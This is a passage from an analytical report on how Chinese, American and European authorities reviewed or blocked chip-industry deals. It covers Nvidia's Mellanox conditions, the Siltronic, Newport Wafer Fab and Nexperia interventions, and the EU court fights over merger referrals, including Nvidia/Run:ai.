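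| Dedicated network equipment such as InfiniBand | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| High-speed Ethernet adapters | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

Competition lawyers call this danger a conglomerate effect, in which a company that dominates one product uses it to win sales of another. A Chinese cloud company that needed Nvidia's GPUs might have had to buy Mellanox's networking equipment too, or might have found that the GPUs ran badly with other companies' equipment. Akin Gump notes that SAMR relies on this theory more readily than other big authorities do, but Britain's CMA made a similar argument in the Arm case a year later.

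### The seven conditions

SAMR's decision covers Nvidia, Mellanox and the merged company. EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* summarises the decision, and Akin Gump adds detail.

1. Bundling: Nvidia may not force Chinese customers to buy its GPUs and Mellanox's network equipment together, or stop them from buying either one alone. Nor may it give customers who buy only one of them worse service, prices or software.
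2. Supply: Nvidia must go on selling both products in China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Customers, distributors and server makers must also have the chance to buy and stockpile them for up to a year.
3. Interoperability: Nvidia's GPUs must keep working with other companies' network equipment, and Mellanox's equipment with other companies' accelerators.
4. Open-source software: Mellanox must keep its promise to publish the code of the programs that send data between two processors or combine results from many.
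5. Rivals' information: other chip and network makers share technical secrets so that their products will work with Nvidia's. Nvidia must store those secrets separately, sign confidentiality agreements, train its staff, and keep its GPU and network teams apart.
6. Withheld.
7. Withheld.

Conditions on bundling, fair terms and interoperability are common in SAMR's chip decisions. The right to stockpile was new, and the condition on open-source software was unusual. Akin Gump thought that SAMR wanted both at least partly because the American government might tighten its export controls. A customer with a year's supply has time to find another source, and one with a copy of published code can keep using it whatever Washington decides. SAMR set these conditions more than two years before the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China.

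The Mellanox decision was the first that SAMR, or the ministry that ran merger control before it, had published with redactions, according to the law firm Akin Gump. The firm's lawyers guessed that the reason was national security, since some of Mellanox's supercomputing customers probably had military ties. They also mentioned a rumour that SAMR had wanted Nvidia to keep the two companies' research separate. SAMR has since redacted its decision on Synopsys and Ansys too.

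The British authorities later refused promises of this sort in the Arm case because they doubted that anyone could police them. Wei Shilin, a competition lawyer in Beijing, had a similar doubt about Nvidia's promises to China. He told the Global Times that supervising a high-tech company is hard in practice and that this gave Nvidia a lot of room in how it kept its promises (倪, 2024, *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*). SAMR has published no account of how its monitoring went, so outsiders cannot tell whether the conditions affected what Chinese customers paid or could buy.

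### A duty to supply and a ban on supplying

In August 2022 the American government began to require licences for exporting Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and H100, to China, along with any system that contained them. Nvidia responded by selling slower versions there. Washington restricted those in October 2023 and an even weaker chip, the H20, in April 2025. SAMR's supply condition and American law now put conflicting pressures on Nvidia, which chose to keep selling China what it was still allowed to sell.

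The dispute depends on what "non-discriminatory" means. If Nvidia only has to treat all Chinese customers alike, it could meet the condition by offering them the same slower chips, but if it has to treat them like customers in other countries, it would break the condition as soon as it obeyed the August 2022 rules. Deng Feng, a law professor at Peking University, argued more simply in China Daily that Nvidia had broken its commitments and harmed its customers by repeatedly stopping the supply of products because of the American controls.

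The stockpiling right is some evidence against Deng's argument. If SAMR had believed that the supply condition would hold through an American ban, customers would have had little need to store a year's worth of equipment. The right makes most sense if both sides thought Washington might cut off supplies and Nvidia would have to obey. But a cautious regulator might have asked for both protections anyway, in which case the supply condition would apply in full.

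The controls also hit the network equipment indirectly. heise online's *China* points out that Nvidia prefers to sell complete servers with the networking included, and it is not allowed to deliver many of those to China. But a CBS News investigation found Chinese state-backed companies using network equipment that was sold separately. In one case, Globes reports, a company majority-owned by a government fund built a cluster of about 1,000 H800s, one of the slower versions made for China, in May 2024 and linked them with a Mellanox network. Washington had restricted the H800 by then.

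CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing* (2026) argues that the 2020 agreement helped such companies get around American controls. The cluster is weak evidence for that, because the documents do not date the purchase and the company may have bought the chips while they were still legal. Nvidia says it complied with the rules. There is stronger evidence that the supply condition required Nvidia to keep selling the networking equipment that makes many weak chips useful together, and that American rules mostly allowed this.

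China's own restrictions have since made its complaint about supply harder to understand. Nvidia reported in its August 2026 quarterly filing that it had received American licences to sell some H20s in China from August 2025, but that the Chinese government restricted the sales and Nvidia could not sell its stock of them. The same happened with most of the more powerful H200s that Washington licensed from February 2026. Nvidia also says that Chinese officials have encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors. A customer in China may therefore have both an enforceable promise of supply from Nvidia and instructions from its own government not to buy.

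### The investigation and the trade talks

SAMR opened an investigation into Nvidia on 9 December 2024 for suspected breaches of the Anti-Monopoly Law and the 2020 conditions. Washington had announced another round of chip controls a week earlier, and Trump was to return to office six weeks later. Lim (2024), in *Nvidia slapped with a Chinese antitrust probe as Beijing collects 'bargaining chips'*, presented the case as preparation for dealing with Trump. SAMR did not say which conditions it suspected Nvidia of breaking. Nvidia said it was committed to fair competition. Caixin's *Nvidia Asserts Commitment to Fair Competition Amid China Antitrust Probe* (2024) reported that fines could reach 10% of revenue, or more for a severe violation. If SAMR counted worldwide sales, 10% of Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2025 would be about $13 billion, nearly twice the price of Mellanox.

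On 15 September 2025, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the law and the 2020 decision, and said it would investigate further, according to Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025). American and Chinese officials were in Madrid that day for the second day of trade talks, as Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) noted, and over the weekend China had also opened an anti-dumping investigation into American chips. Globes' *China alleges Nvidia violated antitrust laws in buying Mellanox* reported estimates that China was seeking leverage in the talks.

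The only detailed explanation of the finding comes from Nvidia, which reported in a filing that SAMR found it had discriminated unfairly against Chinese customers by selling "degraded products" to comply with American export controls. If that is the whole complaint, SAMR needed little investigation to find the breach, because the United States had published its rules in October 2022 and the industry knew which chips Nvidia could no longer sell in China. Yet SAMR did not open a case until December 2024, and it announced its finding in the middle of trade talks. Competition concerns alone do not explain either date very well.

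Some evidence suggests that the case was about more than trade politics. The American Justice Department and the French competition authority were also looking into Nvidia's position in AI chips, so a Chinese antitrust case against it was not unusual. Slaughter and May report that SAMR generally supervised merger conditions more strictly in 2025. Nvidia may have broken conditions that its filing does not mention. It sells GPUs and networks as a single system, which could raise questions under the conditions on bundling and separate teams. Still, trade politics probably determined when SAMR acted, even if its officials believed that Nvidia had broken its promises.

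After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, the White House said that China would take steps to end its investigations of American chip companies, including the antitrust ones. That description covers Nvidia's case. But in August 2026 Nvidia was still warning investors about possible penalties, including orders affecting its networking business. On 3 December 2026 Reuters reported that SAMR had not yet announced its final findings, in a story The Jerusalem Post published as *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*.

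The accounts could all be accurate if SAMR stopped work on the case without closing it. That would suit the Chinese government well enough, since an open case takes little effort to maintain and SAMR could resume work on it whenever relations worsened.

### What Nvidia's lawyer told Congress

On 2 December 2026 two House of Representatives committees privately interviewed Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, under oath. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs one of them, the Select Committee on China, said that evening that Teter had revealed a "secret agreement" (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). According to Moolenaar, Nvidia promised the Chinese Communist Party that it would not move critical technology to the United States, in order to get the purchase approved. He did not say which technology he meant or whether the promise was still in force.

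The committees released the transcript on 7 December, and ABC News published an Associated Press report on it, *Nvidia agreed to 'non public' conditions with China to get key technology* (2026). Teter testified that Nvidia had agreed to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel, which he said it already planned to do. He believed Chinese regulators feared that a move to the United States would cut off customers in China from the technology. He objected to the word "confidential", saying, "I would say non-public, not confidential from you all."

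Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had used the same phrase at a Senate hearing on 3 December. He said Nvidia had wanted to keep the engineers in Israel and now had about 7,000 employees there, up from 2,500 at the time of the purchase (Shalev, 2026, *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America*).

Moolenaar and Teter seem to be describing the same promise, since a commitment to keep an engineering operation in Israel is also a commitment not to move it to the United States. They disagree about what Nvidia gave up. The growth in Israel supports Teter, since Nvidia is unlikely to have nearly tripled its staff there only to please SAMR. But Nvidia could have changed a plan by itself, and now that the plan is a binding condition, it needs SAMR's consent.

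The two also disagree about secrecy, and each is partly right. SAMR announced in April 2020 that it was withholding two conditions, and Akin Gump, whose partners included a former senior official of the US Commerce Department, wrote about them within a month. Anyone in Washington could have asked Nvidia what they were. But their contents stayed hidden, and CBS News reports that Nvidia waited more than three years to tell investors about the agreement. American merger law gave officials little reason to ask, because the competition agencies considered only competition and CFIUS had no role when an American company bought an Israeli one.

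Reuters could not establish on 3 December whether the promise was one of the two withheld conditions. It probably was, since a later Associated Press report describes a concession that Chinese documents had redacted. The other withheld condition remains unknown.

Some trade experts read the promise more broadly, as a ban on moving Mellanox's production to the United States, according to China Money Network's *Nvidia's China Deal Kept From U.S. Investors Raises National Security Questions* (2026). In the Associated Press's account, Teter testified about engineers. Contract manufacturers made Mellanox's chips, so the engineers and their designs were the part of Mellanox that Nvidia could most easily have moved.

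Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told CBS News that American companies "should not be cutting those deals" because they give China leverage. His worry is reasonable, since breaching the conditions exposes Nvidia to fines based on far more than Mellanox's sales. But without the deal in 2020, Mellanox would have stayed an independent Israeli company with its engineers in the same place, selling to China without an American parent.

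Worry about American export controls could explain why China let the sales of NXP and Tower expire without approval, but its approval of Mellanox seemed inconsistent with that explanation. If Teter's testimony about the regulators' fear is right, SAMR had the same worry about Mellanox and addressed it with a condition. Nobody has explained why a similar condition would not have been enough for Tower, but by 2023 the American controls were much stricter, and SAMR had seen Nvidia obey them despite its promise to supply China.

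### After the six years

The conditions had a six-year term, which ended in April 2026. According to Akin Gump, most of the conditions SAMR had imposed in the previous five years lasted two to five years. SAMR justified the longer term by citing the time and money new competitors would need for research and trial production.

When the conditions' term ended, Nvidia gained only the right to apply for their removal, and SAMR will decide based on competition in the market. The conditions remain binding until SAMR formally lifts them, so it can prolong them without issuing a new decision or publishing a reason.

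If Nvidia asked SAMR to lift the conditions, it would have a good argument on competition. SAMR's concern about bundling rested on Nvidia's share of at least 95% of China's GPU market, but Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the country's market for data centre computing. If it can barely sell AI chips there, it cannot easily use them to force customers to buy its networking equipment. SAMR could reply that it had assessed worldwide markets, where Nvidia is still dominant, or that Nvidia might return to China if the US relaxed its rules. SAMR has also already accused Nvidia of breaking the conditions, and a request to lift them might prompt it to finish that case.

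If the conditions are still in force, SAMR has a say in some decisions Nvidia makes outside China. For example, if Congress or the White House pressed Nvidia to bring Mellanox's engineering to the United States, the company would have to ask SAMR to release it from its promise or else break it. SAMR's power has weakened, though, because Nvidia has less business in China to lose. Its licensed H200 shipments there made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, although it could still sell gaming and workstation chips there.

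US export controls have so far mainly affected GPUs, which Nvidia already made before the merger. Nvidia warns in its filing that the US government might also restrict exports of high-speed network connections to stop customers from building large clusters. Such a rule would stop Nvidia from supplying Mellanox's own products to China, and SAMR could then add a second supply failure to its case.

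## Siltronic, Newport Wafer Fab and Nexperia in Europe

Between 2022 and 2025, the German, British and Dutch governments each used security powers to limit foreign control of a chip company. Germany let a Taiwanese offer for the wafer maker Siltronic expire. Britain made the Chinese-owned company Nexperia sell a Welsh factory it had already bought, and three years later the Dutch government gave itself the power to veto Nexperia's decisions. None of these businesses designs AI chips, though Siltronic makes the wafers on which chips are made. Only the Dutch intervention drew a damaging response from China.

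### Siltronic's offer expires in Berlin

In December 2020, GlobalWafers of Taiwan agreed to buy Munich-based Siltronic, another of the few large wafer suppliers. It offered €145 a share, about €4.4 billion in all. The chemical company Wacker, Siltronic's main shareholder, committed to sell its 30.83% stake if the merger succeeded.

According to Hogan Lovells, the companies filed voluntarily with the German economy ministry in December 2020 and applied for a certificate of non-objection, which confirms that the ministry sees no security problem with a foreign purchase. Competition authorities in Europe, the United States, South Korea and Japan approved the merger. SAMR announced China's conditional approval only on 21 January 2022, ten days before GlobalWafers' offer was due to expire. The ministry had neither approved nor prohibited the purchase when the offer expired on 31 January.

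The ministry's spokesperson said it had been unable to complete every step of the review, and mentioned in particular the Chinese approval, which had arrived only the week before (Euronews, 2022). German security officials had some reason to read the Chinese competition decision, since a promise to supply Chinese customers, like the one Nvidia made when it bought Mellanox, could affect supplies to German customers. But the late approval explains only the last ten days of a 14-month review, and the ministry could have settled everything else by then.

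GlobalWafers said it had made "extremely far-reaching remedy proposals", in a statement quoted by Competition Policy International. CHEManager's *Wacker's Siltronic Deal with GlobalWafers Off* (2022) reports that these included special voting rights for the German government. A ministry that wanted the deal could probably have read one more decision in ten days. A more innocent explanation is that a new German government had taken office in December 2021, and its ministers had had the file for less than two months. Either way, the chip shortage that winter gave them little political reason to hurry the sale of a German supplier.

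The lack of a decision had the same effect as a refusal, because the offer lapsed and Wacker's undertaking became void. The ministry then closed its review without a formal decision, so it never had to justify itself, as Hogan Lovells points out. It had to give reasons in 2020, when the government prohibited the sale of IMST, a German radio technology company, to a Chinese buyer. GlobalWafers asked a court to treat the ministry's silence as clearance, and lost. Qualcomm's bid for NXP lapsed in much the same way without Chinese approval, so the tactic, if it was one, is not unique to China.

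Germany risked little by keeping Siltronic independent. Taiwan wanted closer ties with Europe and did not retaliate. The costs fell mostly on the companies and their investors. Wacker's chief executive argued that the merger would have been good for the German and European chip industries too. GlobalWafers took its expansion money elsewhere, announcing a $5 billion wafer plant in Texas in June 2022.

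### Newport Wafer Fab, bought in 2021 and sold by order

Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales was Britain's largest chip plant. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, already held 14% of it and bought the other 86% on 5 July 2021. Stevens & Bolton's *UK government orders reverse of Chinese takeover of Britain's largest chip plant* (2022) put the price at £63 million.

Parliament had passed the National Security and Investment Act by then, but it did not take full effect until 4 January 2022. To stop buyers from rushing deals through before that date, the Act let ministers review purchases completed since 12 November 2020, the day after the government introduced the bill. If ministers already knew about a purchase, they had six months from the Act's start date to call it in for review. They called in the Newport purchase on 25 May 2022, about six weeks before that deadline.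 Geldards' *National Security And Investment Act 2021* connects the decision with pressure from the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee.

The review ran far past its first deadline because ministers extended it in July, September and October, according to Silicon UK's *UK Government Blocks Newport Wafer Fab Acquisition, Citing National Security*. In those months Britain had three prime ministers and three business secretaries. The third business secretary, Grant Shapps, ordered Nexperia on 16 November 2022 to sell at least 86% of the plant, 16 months after it had bought that share. The government had never before used its retrospective power to undo a completed company purchase, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *UK Government Unwinds Chinese Acquisition of Welsh Wafers* (2022).

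Shapps gave two reasons, both forecasts. The first was that Nexperia might bring compound semiconductor work back to Newport, and the resulting technology could undermine British capabilities. Compound semiconductors combine elements such as gallium and nitrogen and handle high power or high frequencies better than plain silicon. The second reason was that the plant was near a cluster of companies and researchers that specialise in compound semiconductors, and a Chinese-owned neighbour might be able to gain access to their expertise.

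Nexperia objected that it had rescued a struggling plant with more than 500 workers and had offered the government remedies. Shapps did not explain in public why remedies would have failed. He told MPs that he had followed a "quasi-judicial process" (Parallel Parliament, 2022), which describes how he decided but explains little about why. A ban on compound semiconductor work at the site would have dealt directly with his first reason, although officials would have had to police it for years. His second reason is harder to address with a promise, because people who work near each other talk and change jobs.

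Nexperia asked the High Court to review the order but sold the plant before the court ruled. Vishay, an American chipmaker, agreed in November 2023 to buy it for $177 million and completed the purchase in March 2024, after the government cleared it under the same Act. Nexperia might have lost in court anyway. In November 2024, in the first judgment on such an order, the High Court upheld one that had forced LetterOne, an investment group founded by Russian billionaires, to sell a British broadband company. The court left ministers wide discretion over national security.

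Britain got an American owner for the plant with little harm to itself, and Vishay has since announced plans to make silicon carbide chips there. Silicon carbide is a compound semiconductor, so the activity that worried Shapps is coming to Newport under an owner he would have preferred. Nexperia recovered more than its purchase price, though it had also put money into the site. China's foreign ministry accused Britain of stretching the idea of national security, but Beijing did not retaliate with trade measures. Wingtech lost one factory under the order but kept control of Nexperia.

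### Nexperia's talks with The Hague

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars, phones, vacuum cleaners and solar panels. A Chinese investor bought it from NXP in 2017, and Wingtech acquired a majority in December 2019. The Netherlands had no general investment screening law at either time.

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then cuts them into single chips, packages them and tests them at plants in Asia. About 70% of that second stage took place in China, and the rest in Malaysia and the Philippines.

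The Newport order made Nexperia's customers and suppliers nervous about its owner, and Germany shut the company out of a large European subsidy programme. In late 2023 Nexperia asked the Dutch economy ministry for help. Vincent Karremans, the economy minister, described the talks to the lower house of parliament on 4 December 2025 (Tweede Kamer, *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia*). The two sides discussed an independent supervisory board, a security policy and the sale of a substantial minority stake. Some of this needed the Chinese government's consent, so Dutch officials had also been talking to it since the summer of 2025.

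The American government was also applying pressure. In December 2024 it had put Wingtech on its Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive American technology. According to Laurens Dassen of the opposition party Volt, American officials warned the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had no future at the company. On 29 September the American government extended the restrictions to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies on the list, including Nexperia.

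### A law from 1952 and a company court

The next day Karremans issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since parliament passed it in 1952. The Act was written for shortages and lets ministers order owners to keep goods available in preparation for an emergency. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the order forbade changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff for a year. Karremans could block or reverse decisions that might harm the company or Europe's supply, but ordinary production had to continue, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). He did not take ownership, and he said reports that the state had seized control were incorrect.

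Karremans said he acted because Zhang was moving money, technology and confidential knowledge to a foreign company that Zhang controlled and that was not part of Nexperia. He also said there were advanced plans to transfer Nexperia's patents and then close or shrink its European sites. He had received the first signs on 18 September. He told MPs that he had seen the evidence himself and found it very convincing, but would not publish it because that might expose sources.

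On 1 October some of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes over how companies are run. Within about a day the court suspended Zhang. It also appointed a temporary director with a casting vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares with an administrator. Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but no longer has a majority of the votes.

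The government insists that the two interventions were legally separate, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal later took the same view in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a summary of its next ruling. They were still connected, because the state joined the court case as an interested party and its lawyer urged the judges to act quickly. Karremans acknowledged that his order might have encouraged the directors to sue, though he said he did not know.

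Tom van der Lee, an MP for the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, argued that Karremans should have waited for the court. The judges could remove Zhang, whereas the minister could only forbid transfers and punish people who carried them out. Karremans admitted that anything already moved to China would be hard to get back. He replied that he had no assurance the directors would sue or win. They could also have dropped the case at any time, and the court considers only the company's interest.

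That is a good argument for issuing the order on 30 September, but a weaker one for keeping it in force for seven weeks after Zhang was suspended. Karremans also said that no further transfers occurred between his order and the suspension, but that period was too short for this to prove much.

Van der Lee also objected on legal grounds that the 1952 Act deals with goods that may run out, and Nexperia's chips were not about to run out. Karremans replied that Europe and China would go on supplying each other only while each needed the other, and that if the European factories disappeared, Europe's supply would depend on Chinese goodwill. His argument makes sense as policy, but it stretches a law about stocks of goods to cover the future location of an industry, and no court had ruled on whether the law allows that.

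### China's export controls and the carmakers

On 4 October 2025, China required licences for exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Companies did not know how to get a licence or how long it would take, so in practice the measure worked as a ban. The Dutch order became public only on 12 October. Two days later, Karremans wrote to parliament that he had acted without instructions from any other country (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025).

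Nexperia's chips are cheap, but a car cannot leave the factory without them, and carmakers kept only small stocks. In a second letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025) of 19 November, Karremans reported that there were shortages and that production lines had stopped at some customers. Honda halted a plant in Mexico.

Nexperia's Chinese operations also stopped taking direction from its headquarters in Nijmegen, and the European side stopped sending them wafers in a dispute over payment. Even a customer with a Chinese export licence then depended on a plant that was running short of wafers.

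Beijing argued that the Dutch had interfered in a private company and betrayed the trust of a lawful investor. A Chinese official named Wang, quoted by the trade journal WorldECR (2025), called on the Netherlands to "protect the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese investors" and to provide a fair and predictable business environment. Foreign investors in any country would be alarmed that Wingtech, which had bought Nexperia legally, lost control of it within two days, partly because of evidence that the minister would not publish.

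The Dutch government answered that it had acted against one man's conduct, not against China, and that the company could challenge the order in court. It also complained that export controls exist to stop the spread of weapons and that China had cited no clear security grounds. That complaint is fair, but the minister was open to a similar one, since he had used an emergency supply law when there was no supply emergency.

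The order, the court's measures and Washington's action came within a few days of each other, so it is uncertain which of them China was reacting to. Karremans told MPs it remained to be seen whether the order had caused everything that followed. Van der Lee thought Karremans had created a bigger geopolitical incident by not waiting for the court. Beijing might have objected nearly as strongly to the court's measures, which took far more away from Wingtech than the order did.

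The Netherlands had started the standoff, but the United States and China settled the immediate problem in a trade deal announced on 1 November. China set up a process for exemptions, licences began to come through, and Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries for a year. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, keeping only a duty on Nexperia to report transfers of equipment and knowledge. He called this a gesture to match China's and said he would not have made it without China's step. TechRepublic's *Netherlands Pauses Move to Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) described a six-week standoff that had threatened car production in several countries.

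### What the minister had expected

Karremans misjudged how China would retaliate. He told MPs that his officials had considered the possible reactions and did not think an export ban was the most likely, because governments use export controls against weapons programmes and never against a single company. Asked for one lesson, he said that a government has to allow for less likely outcomes.

The estimate is hard to defend. Plants in China packaged most of Nexperia's chips, so stopping their exports was the simplest way for Beijing to hurt Europe. China had already restricted exports of rare earths that year in its dispute with the United States. Dutch officials also knew that Beijing expected a say in Nexperia's ownership, because they had spent the summer discussing the company with Chinese officials, whose consent they needed.

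Secrecy explains part of the failure to prepare. Karremans had 12 days between the first warning and the order, and he feared that Zhang would speed up the transfers if he found out, so he told no other European government beforehand. He informed the countries most involved immediately afterwards, and the European Commission once he knew that European industry would suffer. Dassen said that Karremans could have telephoned his colleagues. Claire Martens-America, from the governing liberal party VVD, compared that to asking the neighbours' chat group whether the fire engine may come.

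Calling allies early would have meant more people knew of the plan for a few days, and it is not obvious what the allies could have done in that time. Asking carmakers about their stocks would have been even riskier. But the ministry had been in talks with Nexperia for almost two years, long enough to work out what would happen to European factories if the Chinese plants stopped delivering. Karremans gave parliament no sign that it had done so.

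He told The Guardian that he would do it all again, which angered Beijing and many MPs. He later regretted how the interview had come across but not the decision. The government is also adding AI, sensors and biotechnology to the fields covered by its investment screening law, which did not exist when Wingtech bought Nexperia. If it had, officials could have examined the sale in advance, when a refusal would have been less disruptive for everyone.

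### Two Nexperias in 2026

In early 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. It found valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been run properly. A conflict of interest had been handled carelessly, and there were indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues as American sanctions approached. He had also stopped honouring agreements with the Dutch ministry. The ruling supports much of what Karremans had said about Zhang, but the court can find mismanagement only after the investigators report. Wingtech criticised the ruling, according to Just Auto.

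The Chinese operations meanwhile adapted to losing European wafers. *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that their managers started looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025. By September 2026 they had resumed work at the Dongguan plant, which used to handle about 70% of Nexperia's shipments. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the Chinese arm's top executive as saying that it began mass production on 12-inch wafers less than 11 months after losing its European wafers. The executive was speaking at a product launch and the article appeared in the state newspaper China Daily, so the claim is weak evidence of volumes or quality.

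Dassen had raised this possibility in December 2025, when he asked whether the intervention would push China to end its dependence on European wafers. Karremans answered that China would have ended it sooner if Zhang had moved the patents and machines. He may be right, but the mutual dependence he set out to protect is shrinking anyway. The Netherlands has kept the European factories and their knowledge, but not the Chinese half of the production chain, which those factories relied on to turn wafers into finished chips.

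Diplomacy has made little progress. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry said that China and the Netherlands had agreed to create a favourable environment for the companies to settle the matter themselves (Wang, 2026, *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*). Nexperia is instead suing Wingtech and three others for $2 billion in damages, alleging that they built a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). A week later Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, still thought the company could reunite with its Chinese operations (TechNode, 2026, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*).

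In mid-November the Enterprise Chamber barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and ordered it to withdraw certain claims from a Chinese court. Wingtech says the ruling violates its rights as a shareholder and that it will contest it, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026). Wingtech's shares fell 8.6% on 16 November and had lost more than 70% of their value since January, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Dutch judges can fine Wingtech, but they cannot force Nexperia's factory in Dongguan to follow instructions from the head office in Nijmegen.

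The court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech says the officials have proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest, but the officials deny planning to divide the company. The ministry and Nexperia had also discussed selling a minority stake in their talks before September 2025. At that time, Wingtech could still have sold the stake by agreement, and the company was undivided.

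## Chip deals that escaped review or were reviewed late

The Netherlands had no screening law to apply when Wingtech bought Nexperia. Governments with well-developed review laws also miss deals, because some targets earn too little to trigger a review, some companies sign a licence instead of buying the target, and some buyers don't file for review. Nvidia's deals with the start-ups Run:ai and Groq, and a Chinese-controlled company's purchase of a small Californian chip business, tested the limits of the authorities' powers.

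### The Illumina judgment

Under Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation, a member state can ask the European Commission to examine a merger below the EU's turnover thresholds if it affects trade between member states and threatens competition in the requesting state. The clause dates from 1989, when the Netherlands and some other states had no merger control of their own. In 2021 the Commission began encouraging states with merger laws to refer deals that fell below their own thresholds.

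Illumina's purchase of Grail, which had no sales in Europe, was the first deal to reach the European Commission this way. Illumina completed the deal in 2021 without waiting for the Commission's decision. The Commission prohibited the merger, fined Illumina €432 million for not waiting and ordered it to give up Grail.

On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decisions to take the case. According to the Court's press release, *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), the Commission may neither encourage nor accept a request from a national authority that has no power over the deal under its own law. According to the summary of the reasoning in Cleary Gottlieb's *Illumina/Grail*, Article 22 was meant to help states without merger rules and to spare companies from filing in several countries, not to serve as a "corrective mechanism" for thresholds that let harmful deals through.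 The regulation already gave lawmakers a way to adjust those thresholds. The judges also thought that companies should be able to predict which authority would review them.

The ruling came too late for Illumina to keep Grail, which it had spun off in June 2024, partly because the American FTC had also opposed the merger. The Commission withdrew its guidance, and seven national authorities withdrew their requests for it to examine Microsoft's deal with the AI start-up Inflection, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*. But on the day of the judgment, Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's competition chief, said the Commission would still accept cases from states with the power to call in small deals, in a statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2024).

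### Nvidia and Run:ai

In April 2024, Nvidia agreed to buy Run:ai, an Israeli start-up whose software divides a cluster's GPUs among waiting jobs. Boyce's *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (2026) gives the price as $700 million. Italy used its call-in power on the deal, and on 30 September, less than four weeks after the Illumina judgment, it asked the Commission to take the case. The Commission accepted a month later.

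EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA* reproduces the Commission's reasons for allowing the deal. Officials examined whether Nvidia could make its GPUs work badly with rival scheduling software, or make Run:ai's software work badly with rival GPUs. They thought Nvidia probably dominated the world market for data centre GPUs. But widely used tools already made those GPUs compatible with other companies' software, as Run:ai's competitors confirmed. Customers could also switch to another supplier or write the software themselves. According to IEU Monitoring, the Commission cleared the purchase without conditions on 20 December 2024, after a first-stage review that took the full 25 working days.

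ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, regretted the decision in its statement *European Commission*. It and other civil society organisations had asked for an in-depth investigation because they thought Run:ai would help Nvidia entrench its dominance in GPUs. The Commission's finding on compatibility is convincing because competitors, who had every reason to complain, supported it. Its finding that Run:ai did not have a significant position "today" is less reassuring because few start-ups have one, which is why authorities call in small deals.

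Although its purchase of Run:ai had been cleared, Nvidia sued on 10 January 2025, asking the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision to accept Italy's request to review the deal. Nvidia already owned Run:ai, so it was suing to protect later purchases. At the hearing in March 2026, its lawyers said the Commission's approach affected all Nvidia's transactions, as Boyce (2026) reported in *Nvidia-Run:ai referral an ‘unlawful attempt’ to expand EU's merger powers, judges told*.

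According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025), Nvidia mainly argues that Italy's power is so loosely defined and discretionary that a request based on it breaches the Illumina judgment. It also argues that Italy made its request too late. A state must make a request within 15 working days of the filing or, if the law requires no filing, of the day the deal is made known to it. It is unclear which day counts for an authority that must first demand a filing.

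The wording of the Illumina rule favours the Commission on the main argument, because Italian law did give the Italian authority power over the deal. The reasoning behind the rule helps Nvidia more. The Court of Justice wanted companies to know in advance who would review them, and no company can predict whether officials will see "concrete risks for competition", the Italian test. The judges at the hearing asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before Italian courts, according to Boyce's *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in* (2026). The question is awkward for Nvidia because the Commission can say the request came from an authority whose jurisdiction nobody had contested in Italy.

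Norway and eight EU countries, including Italy and France, joined the case on the Commission's side, while the American technology lobby group Chamber of Progress supported Nvidia, according to Boyce and Crofts' *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* (2025). The court had not ruled by mid-June 2026. In July 2025, it upheld the Commission's broad discretion to accept requests in a case about the Luxembourg brewer Brasserie Nationale, as Debevoise's *Post-Illumina/Grail* (2025) explains. But that ruling does not settle whether Italy's request was lawful, because Luxembourg has no merger control and its request was therefore the kind that Article 22 was written for.

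### Nvidia and Groq

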